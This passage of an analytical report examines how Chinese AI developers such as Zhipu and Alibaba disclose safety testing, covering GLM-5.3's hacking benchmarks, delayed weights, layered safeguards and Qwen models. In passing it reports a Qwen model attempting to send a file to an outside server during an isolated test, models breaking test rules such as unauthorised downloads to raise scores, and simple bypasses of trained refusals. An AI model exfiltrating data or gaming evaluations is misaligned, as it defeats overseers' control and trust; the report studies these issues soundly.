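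China's official model registry has one entry each for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* points out that this hides a great deal of activity, and lists ten versions from 2025 alone: three from DeepSeek, four from Alibaba and three from Moonshot.

The same published information could give Alibaba very different rates, depending on the counting method. If each of the four Qwen models on ChinaTalk's list came in five sizes, and Alibaba published a safety result for only one size of one model, counting every size would give a rate of 1 in 20, or 5%. Counting each model once would give 1 in 4, or 25%. The registry's method would give 100%, because it treats Qwen as a single entry, and that entry would have at least one result.

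The same adjustment can be applied to all nine developers. If model families averaged five releases each, the 857 releases would make up about 171 families. At most 31 families (18%) would have a published result, and at most nine (5%) would have had one by launch. These are upper limits because several results could belong to the same family. Families would have to average about fourteen releases before half of them could have a result. The exact percentage depends on the assumed family size, but it is safe to conclude that most Chinese models came out without a published safety result.

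No method is clearly the fairest. The largest model in a family is usually the most capable, so if it can't help with a cyberattack, the smaller ones probably can't either. That is a good reason to ignore the smaller sizes when a company has published a result for the largest. Snapshots are different, because the developer may have trained the model further and made it better at hacking. The testing promise in the Alliance commitments also covers such updates.

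### What the count says about the pledges

The 826 releases without a published result can't all be counted as broken promises. Of the nine developers, only Zhipu and MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), DeepSeek and Tencent signed only the Alliance commitments, which require testing but not published results. Moonshot and StepFun are not on either list of signatories. The count also includes releases from as early as 2021, well before either pledge existed.

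Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, became common only from late 2024, so their figures are more relevant to the period after the pledges. According to SecurityLab, 93% of them have no published test results. This is barely better than the figure for the whole sample, so releases from 2021 to 2023 are not the main reason the overall publication rate is so low.

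The cut-off date makes recent models look slightly worse than they may turn out to be. Any model released after 4 August 2026 had less than 42 days, the median delay for late results, before SemiAnalysis stopped counting. Concordia AI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on 26 November 2026, more than two months too late to be counted. If "0813" refers to a release on 13 August, the delay was 105 days. A recount in early 2027 would probably find a few more results for models from the summer of 2026, though none could count as disclosure at launch.

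A larger limitation is that SemiAnalysis could count only what companies had made public. China Economic Review notes that companies could have tested the other models privately. SecurityLab's article makes the same point, but its headline claims that China has thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley, which the count doesn't support. A company that tested every model thoroughly and published nothing would score the same as one that tested nothing. The researchers may also have missed some documents, particularly short notes that a company later moved or deleted.

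The count also does not show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because it includes no American companies. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to every model size and snapshot from Google, Meta and OpenAI, which would lower their rates too.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

For the December 2025 edition of its Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) instead graded each company on a fixed list of questions about how it builds, tests and distributes its models. CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives, for each question, the evidence, a score of 1 or 0, the reason for the score and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

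This method is stricter about content than the SemiAnalysis count. For example, DeepSeek got no point on the question of how it acquired its training data. It had disclosed that it trained the base model behind R1, its reasoning model, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it licenses some data from other companies. But the graders could not tell whether it had collected the material itself or used existing datasets, and its account of how it turned the base model into R1 was incomplete.

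DeepSeek earned four points on the first fifteen questions, which are all about data. Two were for explaining the source and purpose of its synthetic data (training text that a model generates), and two were for describing how it processes data and why. It got no point on the next question, which asks how it carries out each processing method.

A safety result can also name a method without explaining it. A company might write that it tested a model for biological risks to help prevent weapons development, but an expert would still need to know what the testers asked and how they judged the answers. If SemiAnalysis had required results to include these details, some of the 31 would probably have failed.

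A developer also earns the index's point on the pay and conditions of people who write or label training data if it discloses that it doesn't know them. It can earn the point on payments for licensed data by saying that its contracts forbid disclosure. A similar rule would work well for frontier risk. The statement "We did not test this model for biological risks" would give readers more information than silence, though it isn't reassuring, and hospitals or governments could consider it before using the model.

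Stanford CRFM's index gives each company one set of scores, so it doesn't have to count sizes and snapshots. A good score may therefore reflect one well-documented model while the company's other releases have almost no documentation. The index also gives credit for late disclosure. Some of the evidence in DeepSeek's report comes from the supplement to a *Nature* paper published in September 2025, eight months after R1. Readers who want to know what was available on launch day still have to check the date of each document.

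One of DeepSeek's successful answers illustrates how companies use the word "safety". DeepSeek says it filters out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement to ensure the quality, safety and diversity of its data. Most of this is content security. A developer worried about frontier risk might also remove detailed instructions for growing dangerous pathogens, but DeepSeek's list includes nothing of the kind.

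## Zhipu and the GLM models

Of the three main developers, only Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework, and it accepted a deadline. The material it released about GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is probably the closest any Chinese developer has come to publishing a frontier risk evaluation.

### The missing framework

Zhipu's framework was due by 10 February 2025, and there is no sign that the company met the deadline. METR's comparison of published frameworks, updated ten months later, covers twelve companies but not Zhipu. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how eight developers make safety decisions, audit their work and oversee it. Its entry for Zhipu on each of these points was "No safety framework publicly found", the same as for DeepSeek and Alibaba.

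Zhipu itself, however, described its framework as "Published & Implementation in progress" in a Future of Life Institute survey earlier in 2025. The institute had asked Seoul signatories to pick the description that best fitted their framework, and one option was for companies that had not published one yet. The institute's November 2025 record lists the same status for Zhipu's framework, but it probably just repeats this answer.

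Both accounts could be honest. Zhipu may have had in mind a general policy page or a Chinese document that the reviewers missed, or it may have given a framework to regulators and considered that enough. But the Seoul commitments call for publication, and the public can make little use of a framework that the institute's reviewers couldn't find.

Zhipu held back GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability. A company would normally cite the rule behind such a decision, but the GLM-5.3 model card mentions neither a safety framework nor a threshold. The most likely explanation is that Zhipu still had no public safety framework in August 2026, 18 months after the deadline.

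### Zhipu's survey answers

Some of Zhipu's other answers were stronger than those of xAI and OpenAI, which the institute printed alongside. One question was about task-specific fine-tuning, in which testers train a model to do a dangerous task and then measure how well it performs. Zhipu claimed to have done this for biology, chemistry, persuasion, offensive hacking and politics before releasing its flagship model of the time. xAI and OpenAI had done no such tests. OpenAI said it tests versions of its models that don't refuse, which it considers appropriate for models whose weights it keeps private.

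Fine-tuning tests suit Zhipu because it gives away its model weights. A company that does this should assume that somebody will retrain the model for a bad purpose, so it needs to know what the retrained model could do. Zhipu didn't list "Deceptive alignment / Autonomy", the survey option closest to loss of control. Zhipu added "Political" itself, and that area may have more to do with content security.

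If these answers are accurate, Zhipu already had internal frontier risk evaluations on biology, chemistry and hacking in 2025. The survey answer doesn't name the model, describe the method or give a result, so it isn't a published evaluation. But it makes the lack of published results harder to excuse, because running the tests is most of the work and Zhipu says it has done that. The Seoul pledge's exception for information that increases risk could cover the training recipes, but it would hardly cover a sentence on whether the retrained model was dangerous.

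A ticked box is weak evidence, so it helps to know how many people could have done the work. In the survey, Zhipu declined to describe its safety teams, calling the matter confidential. By the later review, the Future of Life Institute had a fuller answer, which listed an evaluation team, a safety team and a post-training team, with 20 to 30 technical staff in total. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. A group of that size could plausibly run fine-tuning tests in several areas, though the post-training staff presumably spend much of their time making the model more useful.

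Zhipu also told the institute that it has a formal policy of notifying regulators if testing shows that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if it never releases the model. xAI and OpenAI had no written policy of this kind. Zhipu would need to define unacceptable risk to apply its policy, so it may well have unpublished thresholds. The policy covers only regulators, so the public might not learn that a GLM model had exceeded the threshold.

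Zhipu was also asked whether it had a plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, safe and controllable. It said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models "have not yet reached the level of AGI". This is an odd reason, since outsiders can do more to improve a plan before the company needs it than afterwards.

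Zhipu claimed four of the five emergency capabilities listed, including round-the-clock contacts with government agencies and a tested ability to return all users to an earlier version of a model within 12 hours. It did not claim to have held a live drill. Some of these capabilities would be useful for models on Zhipu's own servers, but not for downloaded copies.

### The releases before GLM-5.3

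Zhipu launched GLM-4.5 on 28 July 2025 and published a technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), in August. The report includes a safety result, which most Chinese releases lack. Zhipu ran the model on SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensive language, bias, mental health, privacy and illegal activities.

This mostly tests whether a model can identify good behaviour. A model could correctly pick "report the flaw to the owner" as the right response to a security hole and still be very good at exploiting it. The result therefore doesn't concern frontier risk. It also came out after launch, when the weights had been available to download for more than a week.

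The next generation, GLM-5, was much more capable. Released in February 2026, it has 744 billion parameters, of which it uses about 40 billion at a time, and Zhipu trained it entirely on Huawei chips, according to TechBriefly (2026). The technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to score 50 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work. GLM-5.1 followed on 7 April. Zhipu advertised it as able to work on a single coding task for up to eight hours without help, planning the work, running the code and fixing what went wrong. GLM-5.2, released in June, was also built for long tasks.

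Long, unsupervised coding work is relevant to frontier risk because an attacker breaking into a network also has to plan, run code, see what fails and try again, often for hours. If a model got better at this kind of work, that would be a good reason to repeat any hacking evaluation.

The evidence on how far Zhipu reported evaluations of dangerous capabilities for GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 is indirect. SecurityLab singled out GLM-5.3 as the release that came closest to such an evaluation, so whatever Zhipu published about the other three presumably fell further short of one. About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, Zhipu published hacking scores for it in the GLM-5.3 model card, for comparison.

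Zhipu's models were already useful for hacking before the company held one back. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time of its release. Hugging Face used it to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models after American models had refused to help, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Hugging Face's experience is a good argument for models that refuse less, since defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

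### The launch of GLM-5.3

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had promised something "epic plus" after the rival developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and a commenter on social media asked him whether GLM still had a chance. Lü (2026) reports this exchange in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, an article for Yicai, and adds that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement therefore came from post-training: longer training, more varied tasks and more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

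On 14 August 2026, Zhipu announced the model and published its test scores, but not its weights. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company planned to release the weights in about two weeks, after completing security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. A small group of launch partners would get access first. The most sensitive hacking functions would be available only to verified users, through a "trusted access" programme.

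Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, which follows Chinese safety practice closely, told Reuters that to the best of his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. He took this case as a sign that "open-weight risk management practices in China are becoming more sophisticated". His claim covers only public justifications, so other labs may have delayed weights without giving a reason, or cited safety only in private.

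Zhipu gave two rather different accounts of how GLM-5.3 became so good at hacking. In the model card, the company lists "Emergent Cyber Capability" as one of the model's two main advances and writes that this ability grew faster than expected. But Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Zhipu trained the model to hack and it improved much more than the company had planned. Zhipu's admission that it misjudged a dangerous ability is useful, and it suggests that forecasts are a poor substitute for testing.

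GLM-5.3's base model was unchanged, but post-training alone more than doubled some of its hacking scores. It would therefore be a mistake for a company to skip a full risk assessment of an update because the base model is the same.

### What the hacking scores measure

Zhipu published results on three hacking benchmarks. CyberGym tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real. ExploitBench and ExploitGym test whether the model can turn a flaw into a working attack.

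| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours (out of 869) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model, and Mythos 5 is a restricted version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. Baptista and Chen give the Anthropic figures as Zhipu's scores for Mythos 5, but the model card labels the same figures "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The label matters because safeguards can lower a model's score on a hacking test.

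Much of the press coverage led with CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 came first, but that result is the least informative of the three. GLM-5.3 beat the Anthropic model by 0.7 percentage points, or about eleven of 1,507 tasks. Zhipu ran the test once, so chance could easily explain the gap. GLM-5.2 had already scored 77.2% on the same test.

The results on developing attacks are more worrying. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours, though it was still well behind the American models. Its ExploitBench score of 54.4% is an average of how far it got on each of 41 tasks, so it doesn't mean that more than half of its attacks worked.

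Zhipu describes its testing methods in more detail than most developers do, enough that another specialist could try to repeat the tests. The model card lists the software that ran the model, the time limits and the number of attempts. It also describes precautions against cheating, such as blocking most websites and deleting the project history, where a model might find the answer.

Zhipu doesn't say whether it ran the tests before or after training GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious requests. If the model refused some of the tasks, the scores understate what an attacker could get from a copy with the refusals removed.

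To guard against cheating on one coding test, Zhipu used automated checks for what it calls "malicious behaviors", such as downloading software without permission. Breaking the rules to get a better score is a mild form of the behaviour that people who worry about loss of control look for. Zhipu could have published a small but real result on that risk by reporting how often its checks caught GLM-5.3 doing this, but it gives only the scores.

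### Red-teaming other people's software

At launch, Zhipu also published the results of what it called red-teaming. According to Lü, Zhipu and more than ten security teams had used its models to look for flaws in real software since the release of GLM-5.2. After initial screening and the removal of duplicates, they had found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some could cause widespread crashes in Android, Windows and macOS.

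ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities among the partners, as well as security firms such as Qi An-Xin, Venustech and DarkNavy. Zhipu submitted the flaws to two national vulnerability databases, CNVD and CNNVD, so that the software's makers could fix them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Zhipu also opened a public register, the Z.ai Security Disclosure Ledger.

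The word "red-teaming" is confusing here because Zhipu's partners used the AI model to attack other software, while the red-teaming Zhipu promised in Seoul requires attacking the model itself. The partners' kind of work can reveal a lot about what a model can do, arguably more than a benchmark, because the flaws were real rather than planted. But it doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 would help a criminal who asked.

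The figures are also hard to attribute to one model, because the work began with GLM-5.2 and Zhipu's totals cover its models as a group. The totals don't show how many of the flaws GLM-5.3 found, how many people helped, or how many false alarms those people had to discard.

### Protections that stay on the server

Zhipu described three layers of protection at launch. 证券时报's *Anthropic报告点名智谱GLM-5.3 称其网络安全能力增强*, an article in the Chinese financial newspaper Securities Times, explains them:

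- Filters outside the model identify and block abusive requests.
- While the model is working, a second check looks at what the task seems to be for.
- Zhipu trained the model itself to refuse dangerous requests.

Zhipu wanted these layers to let through legitimate work, such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security tests. Such work is hard to tell from misuse, because someone who has to fix a flaw and someone who wants to exploit it might use identical words to ask for proof that it is real.

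The first two layers run on Zhipu's servers, and the company said that only the third would still work once the weights were public. According to Axios, it also acknowledged on X that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model. Few developers state these limits so plainly.

It also makes the trusted access programme hard to understand. Zhipu planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but the weights contain all the model's abilities. After their release, an unverified user only had to get past the model's trained refusals. That may not have been difficult. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a study by Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

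### Two weeks of assessment

Zhipu released the weights on 28 August, fourteen days after the announcement. In a statement quoted in IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), the company said it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's advanced cyber abilities.

The delay probably did some good. It gave Zhipu time to strengthen the refusal training, the only protection that would survive the release, and it gave defenders a short head start. Zhipu also launched an "Open Source Shield" programme at the same time, which audits selected open-source projects and gives their maintainers access to a model for defensive work. But two weeks is very little time to fix hundreds of serious flaws, and many organisations take longer than that to install an existing fix.

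It is less clear that the assessment could have stopped the release. Zhipu announced the approximate date before it had finished the tests, and then kept to it. The company may have been confident because of earlier internal results, or it may have been ready to wait longer if the results were bad. Outsiders can't tell, because Zhipu never published a threshold for withholding the weights. For example, Zhipu could have said publicly, before testing, that it would not release a model that completed more than 100 ExploitGym tasks in six hours unless its refusals held up against fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 completed 130, so everyone would have known that Zhipu had to use the two weeks to show that the model's refusals held up.

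A published threshold would also explain why Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds but apparently not GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3's greater ability to build attacks is a sensible reason to treat the two models differently. Without a threshold, though, readers have to infer that reason from the scores, and they can't predict what Zhipu will do with its next model.

As a further safeguard, the licence requires companies with annual revenue above $10 billion to undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. This covers large cloud providers, which could reach many users, but not smaller hosting companies or people who run the model on their own computers. Criminals are also unlikely to comply with the licence.

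### What the model card contains

The GLM-5.3 model card has benchmark scores, instructions for running the model and long notes on test settings. It has no safety section and doesn't mention the two-week assessment, the three layers of protection or the warning that only one of those layers still works.

Zhipu also does not seem to have published a separate evaluation note with the results. The 14 August announcement can't contain them because the assessment had not finished. The card refers readers to the GLM-5 technical report, which predates GLM-5.3 by six months and so can't include tests of it.

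Even a short note could have been useful if it covered how often the final model helped with malicious requests, how this changed over the two weeks, and how well its refusals held up after fine-tuning. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it already ran fine-tuning tests, so it should not have needed a new method for the last item. A sentence on biological and chemical weapons would also have helped, even if only to state that Zhipu had not tested for them.

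The omissions matter more because the model has spread widely. Its download page recorded about 410,000 downloads in one month, and others have published dozens of modified versions. Most of these users have probably never read the launch announcement or the Reuters story.

### Whether a selling point can be a risk disclosure

The GLM-5.3 hacking scores are a selling point, since Zhipu presented them next to the model's coding scores and compared them with competitors' scores. On 16 September, Zhipu said cybersecurity had become its first specialised field to bring in large-scale revenue, with 100 security companies using GLM models in their products and work, according to 证券时报. The company needs the revenue; in August, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable", eWeek reports.

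Even if Zhipu published the scores for commercial reasons, a hospital's security team can learn from them that a free model is now fairly good at building attacks. In the launch announcement, Zhipu also gave the model's hacking ability as its reason for withholding the weights, and warned that it would lose control of them. That is more than a company would do if it only wanted to boast. The announcement and the scores together therefore count as a risk disclosure, though an incomplete one.

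The GLM-5.3 model card describes the model as "state of the art" at finding vulnerabilities but gives no indication that this might be a problem.

The more serious weakness is that Zhipu's choices about what to publish are largely consistent with disclosing only what helps sales. Zhipu claimed in 2025 to have tested for biological, chemical and hacking risks, but of these, only hacking appears in the GLM-5.3 card. Hacking is one of the few dangerous abilities a company can sell, because defenders will pay for it. Zhipu also published how well the model attacks software, which attracts customers, but omitted how often it refuses to do so for a criminal, which might not attract them.

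Zhipu may have had a more innocent reason, since hacking benchmarks are public and easier to run than biological tests. It may also have concluded that hacking was the only risk that had changed much since GLM-5.2. If so, Zhipu could have said this in one line of the card.

### GLM-4.5 and GLM-5.3 on the checklist

The two releases are a little over a year apart, and both came after Zhipu had signed both pledges.

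| Question | GLM-4.5 (July 2025) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework? | None found | None found |
| 2. Thresholds? | None found | None found |
| 3. Promise to withhold a model? | None found | No general promise, but Zhipu delayed the weights by two weeks |
| 4. Safety testing before release? | A multiple-choice test, with results published after launch | An assessment before the weights came out, without published results |
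| 5. Frontier risk evaluation? | No | Partly, for hacking only |
| 6. Capabilities, limitations and risks? | Capabilities in detail, little on severe risks | Capabilities in detail, with the hacking risk in the announcement but not in the card |
| 7. Role of outsiders in checking the company's work? | Not explained | Not explained, though partners helped to find flaws in other software |

The biggest change is on question 5. In 2025, Zhipu published nothing about GLM-4.5 that would help readers judge whether it could contribute to a severe attack. With GLM-5.3, readers could see the model's hacking scores two weeks before anyone could download it, so the scores count as disclosure at launch for everyone who uses the weights.

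The answers to questions 1 and 2 are the same for both models, although the Seoul commitments are clearest on these questions. Zhipu would also find it hard to argue that GLM-5.3 isn't a frontier model and so falls outside the pledge, because the company advertised the model's score of 60 on the Artificial Analysis index as putting it in the same range as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhipu published a score on a general safety test for GLM-4.5, but the newer GLM-5.3 card has no score for harmful answers, bias or privacy. A school or clinic considering GLM-5.3 therefore has less information about its everyday behaviour than it would have had about GLM-4.5.

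## Alibaba and the Qwen models

Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, so it has promised the public less than Zhipu has. The Alliance commitments require it to disclose how it governs safety and to describe each model's capabilities, limitations and risks, but not to publish a safety framework or test results.

Alibaba has done some of this in general terms. It has published much less about severe risks, and the most specific statements date from the November 2026 launch of Qwen4-Max, its current flagship.

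### Company-wide rules

Alibaba sets out its general rules on an undated web page, *Model Governance*. The page lists six principles, including privacy protection and "Trustworthiness and Controllability", and four phases of safety work: algorithm design, training, safety evaluation and content generation. Much of the rest covers prohibited uses of Qwen, such as exploiting children, committing fraud or promoting terrorism.

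The page partly meets the Alliance promise to disclose safety governance measures, but it is not a safety framework because it has no thresholds and no plan for a model that turns out to be dangerous. It doesn't mention chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control. The closest it comes to a frontier risk is a rule against customers interfering with power grids, healthcare databases or voting machines. It doesn't disclose whether Qwen could help someone break into a power grid.

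Enforcement relies on automated checks, human review and reports from users. Alibaba can remove content, limit accounts or end access to its services, but none of this stops someone who runs a downloaded copy. The page also lists legal action, which might deter a company but probably not an anonymous criminal.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no fuller document, and Alibaba isn't among the developers whose policies METR compared.

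### The Qwen3 technical report

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the main document for Alibaba's big open-weight release of 2025. Stanford's transparency graders relied on it when they assessed the company that December. As quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, it describes 36 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data in 119 languages and dialects, including material on coding, science and engineering, books, and synthetic data. The graders gave Alibaba no point for explaining how it acquired the data.

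That description also leaves unclear whether "science" includes material relevant to frontier risk, such as detailed laboratory methods for growing dangerous pathogens, or whether Alibaba removed it.

The evidence on dangerous-capability tests is indirect. In the SemiAnalysis count, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to such an evaluation, with its hacking scores. Anything Alibaba had published about Qwen3 and its successors by mid-September 2026 therefore presumably revealed less about dangerous capabilities than those scores did.

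### Qwen3Guard

Alibaba has also published Qwen3Guard, a family of small models that classify text as harmful or not. A company can use one to check users' questions to a chatbot, the chatbot's replies, or both.

*SalamahBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic language models, describes two variants. The generative variant labels a question or a reply as safe, unsafe or controversial. It also assigns a harm category, such as violent acts or non-violent illegal acts, and records whether the chatbot refused. The stream variant checks each token as the chatbot writes it, so an operator could cut off a harmful reply partway through.

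Both Qwen3Guard variants come in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. According to *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, Alibaba trained them on 1.19 million examples, compared with about 515,000 for NemotronGuard, a similar filter. Users can't define their own risk categories, so a company particularly worried about pathogens can't add a category for them. The existing categories also describe the type of harm more than its scale, so a request for malware might fall into the same category as a request for shoplifting tips.

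According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the generative variant ranked first on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks. The report's tables give F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If 100 texts are harmful and a filter flags 90 texts, 81 of them correctly, it catches 81% of the harmful texts and 90% of its alarms are correct, which gives an F1 score of about 85%.

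Qwen3Guard's score measures how well the filter sorts a set of texts, so it could be the same whether or not Qwen3 could explain how to make a nerve agent. A frontier risk evaluation of Qwen3 would measure how much the model itself could help an attacker.

Publishing the filter is still useful. A small company can use it to protect its customers, and Alibaba could reasonably count it among its safety measures for open-source models. The filter would also make basic content tests easy to run. *SalamahBench* uses the 8-billion-parameter version for its safety evaluation, and Alibaba could run a similar test on each new Qwen model and publish the share of unsafe replies. It would need to explain how it counted replies classed as controversial. Qwen3Guard treats these as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode, so switching from strict to loose mode could improve a model's score without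 changing the model.

### Open and closed flagships

Alibaba usually doesn't release the weights of its Max models, the top of the Qwen range. Qwen3-Max had closed weights in September 2025, as did Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Qwen3.8-Max, launched in August 2026, had open weights, but Alibaba returned to closed weights with Qwen4-Max. That decision is weak evidence that Alibaba considered Qwen4-Max too dangerous to release, since it had also kept much weaker models closed.

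The documentation for closed models can be thin. In the launch post for the first of these, *Qwen3-Max* (Qwen Team, 2025), Alibaba asks researchers to cite the post itself, which suggests there was no separate technical report. The post also cites the Qwen3 report, but that came out four months earlier, so it can't contain tests of Qwen3-Max.

Opening the weights didn't guarantee better documentation. Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, is one of the largest open-weight models in the world, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card for it. Users would normally look in those documents for a model's limitations and risks.

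The downloadable version was less capable than the one on Alibaba's servers. It couldn't read images, and it lacked the hosted model's context window of one million tokens, enough to take in a very large amount of text or code at once. These limits might make it slightly less useful to an attacker studying a big piece of software, but commercial reasons for them seem more likely. Alibaba released the smaller Qwen3.8-27B with all its features, under a standard licence that allows almost any use.

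The licence for Qwen3.8-Max also looks mainly commercial. Very large users have to credit Alibaba, and companies need a separate licence if they earn more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model or from coding assistants built on it. Zhipu's licence for GLM-5.3 at least requires a security review from the largest companies that want to offer the model as a service.

At the launch, Alibaba emphasised how long Qwen3.8-Max could work without human help. As an example, it had the model build "oh-my-cli", a program for running AI agents that keeps improving itself using feedback from users and its own test data. Alibaba open-sourced the program, according to Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026). Software that rewrites itself is an obvious candidate for a loss-of-control test, and signatories to the Alliance commitments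 agree to assess the risks of agents. Xinhua doesn't mention such a test, but a short news story could easily omit it.

### Alibaba's own hacking model

In September 2026, Alibaba's security model XekRung-27B ranked first on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding software flaws, with a score of 88.9%. It was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking, according to *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网). GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5% in Zhipu's own test a month earlier.

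The score measures a specialised model's capability and does not assess risk, so it is weak evidence about Qwen. It does show that Alibaba has people who know how to build and test AI for hacking, so the company could not easily cite a lack of expertise if it released a Qwen model without a hacking evaluation.

### The safety measures in Qwen4-Max

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026, five days after opening a limited preview. This time it described two measures against frontier risks. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the company removed training data meant to improve attack skills but kept data on defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

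Removing data from training can be a stronger protection than teaching a model to refuse, because neither persuading the model nor removing its refusals supplies knowledge it never learned. This is especially valuable for open-weight models, so it is a little odd that Alibaba announced it for a closed one. However, Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reports that the company plans to open-source smaller models based on the same technologies. If Alibaba trains them on the same filtered data, they will have this protection too.

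It is hard to know how well the filtering worked. Finding a flaw is the first step in exploiting it, and a model that is very good at general programming may be able to work out the remaining steps. Alibaba could have published Qwen4-Max's scores on an attack-building test such as ExploitBench, next to those of Qwen3.8-Max. If Qwen4-Max were better at fixing flaws but no better at exploiting them, that would be good evidence that the filtering worked.

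Chemistry is a similar case. At launch, Alibaba said that Qwen4 had worked autonomously for 48 hours, screened 2.7 million candidate molecules and produced a new coolant after four rounds of design, synthesis and testing. In a separate drug discovery project, the model improved a molecule's estimated binding to an Alzheimer's target about 3.6-fold. Both examples are in 凤凰网's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng. Designing a coolant is harmless, but a model that can search for useful molecules might also be able to search for toxic ones. The demonstrations make a chemical risk evaluation more important, and a statement that Alibaba added safety training does not replace one.

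Neither measure deals directly with loss of control. Stan links the new emphasis on safety to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including a report by the Canadian developer Cohere that the open-weight Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. A model with no knowledge of malware or nerve agents could still attempt such a transfer.

### What Alibaba told Reuters

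Alibaba gave some test results to Reuters, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters*. On a test of writing secure code, Qwen4-Max scored 14.7%, up from 8% for its predecessor. The company also said it had found no evidence in internal evaluations that the model could significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

The secure-code score measures whether the programs the model writes are safe to use. That matters to a bank that wants to use Qwen4-Max for programming, and 14.7% is not very reassuring if it means the model failed more than 85% of the tasks. But the score has little to do with whether the model would help someone attack the bank.

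The statement about dangerous tasks is much closer to a frontier risk evaluation. It includes a model name, a clear date and a finding on the right question, which is how much help the model adds. But "dangerous tasks" is vague. Readers would need to know which tasks Alibaba tested, whether the testers were novices or experts, whether the model could refuse, and how large an increase Alibaba would consider significant. A novice with a chatbot might do twice as well as one with only a search engine and still fail to make anything dangerous, and two companies could reasonably disagree about whether that increase is significant.

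### Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max on the checklist

The two models have the same total number of parameters and came out 15 weeks apart, so they make a fairly good comparison between an open and a closed release.

| Question | Qwen3.8-Max (open weights, August 2026) | Qwen4-Max (closed weights, November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety framework? | None found | None found |
| 2. Thresholds? | None found | None found |
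| 3. Promise to withhold a model? | None found | None found |
| 4. Safety testing before release? | None found | Internal evaluations, mentioned to Reuters |
| 5. Frontier risk evaluation? | None found | A general finding in the press, without a method |
| 6. Capabilities, limitations and risks? | Capabilities in the launch announcement, but no model card or technical report at first | Capabilities in detail, with measures against hacking and weapons risks |
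| 7. Role of outsiders in checking the company's work? | Not explained | Not explained |

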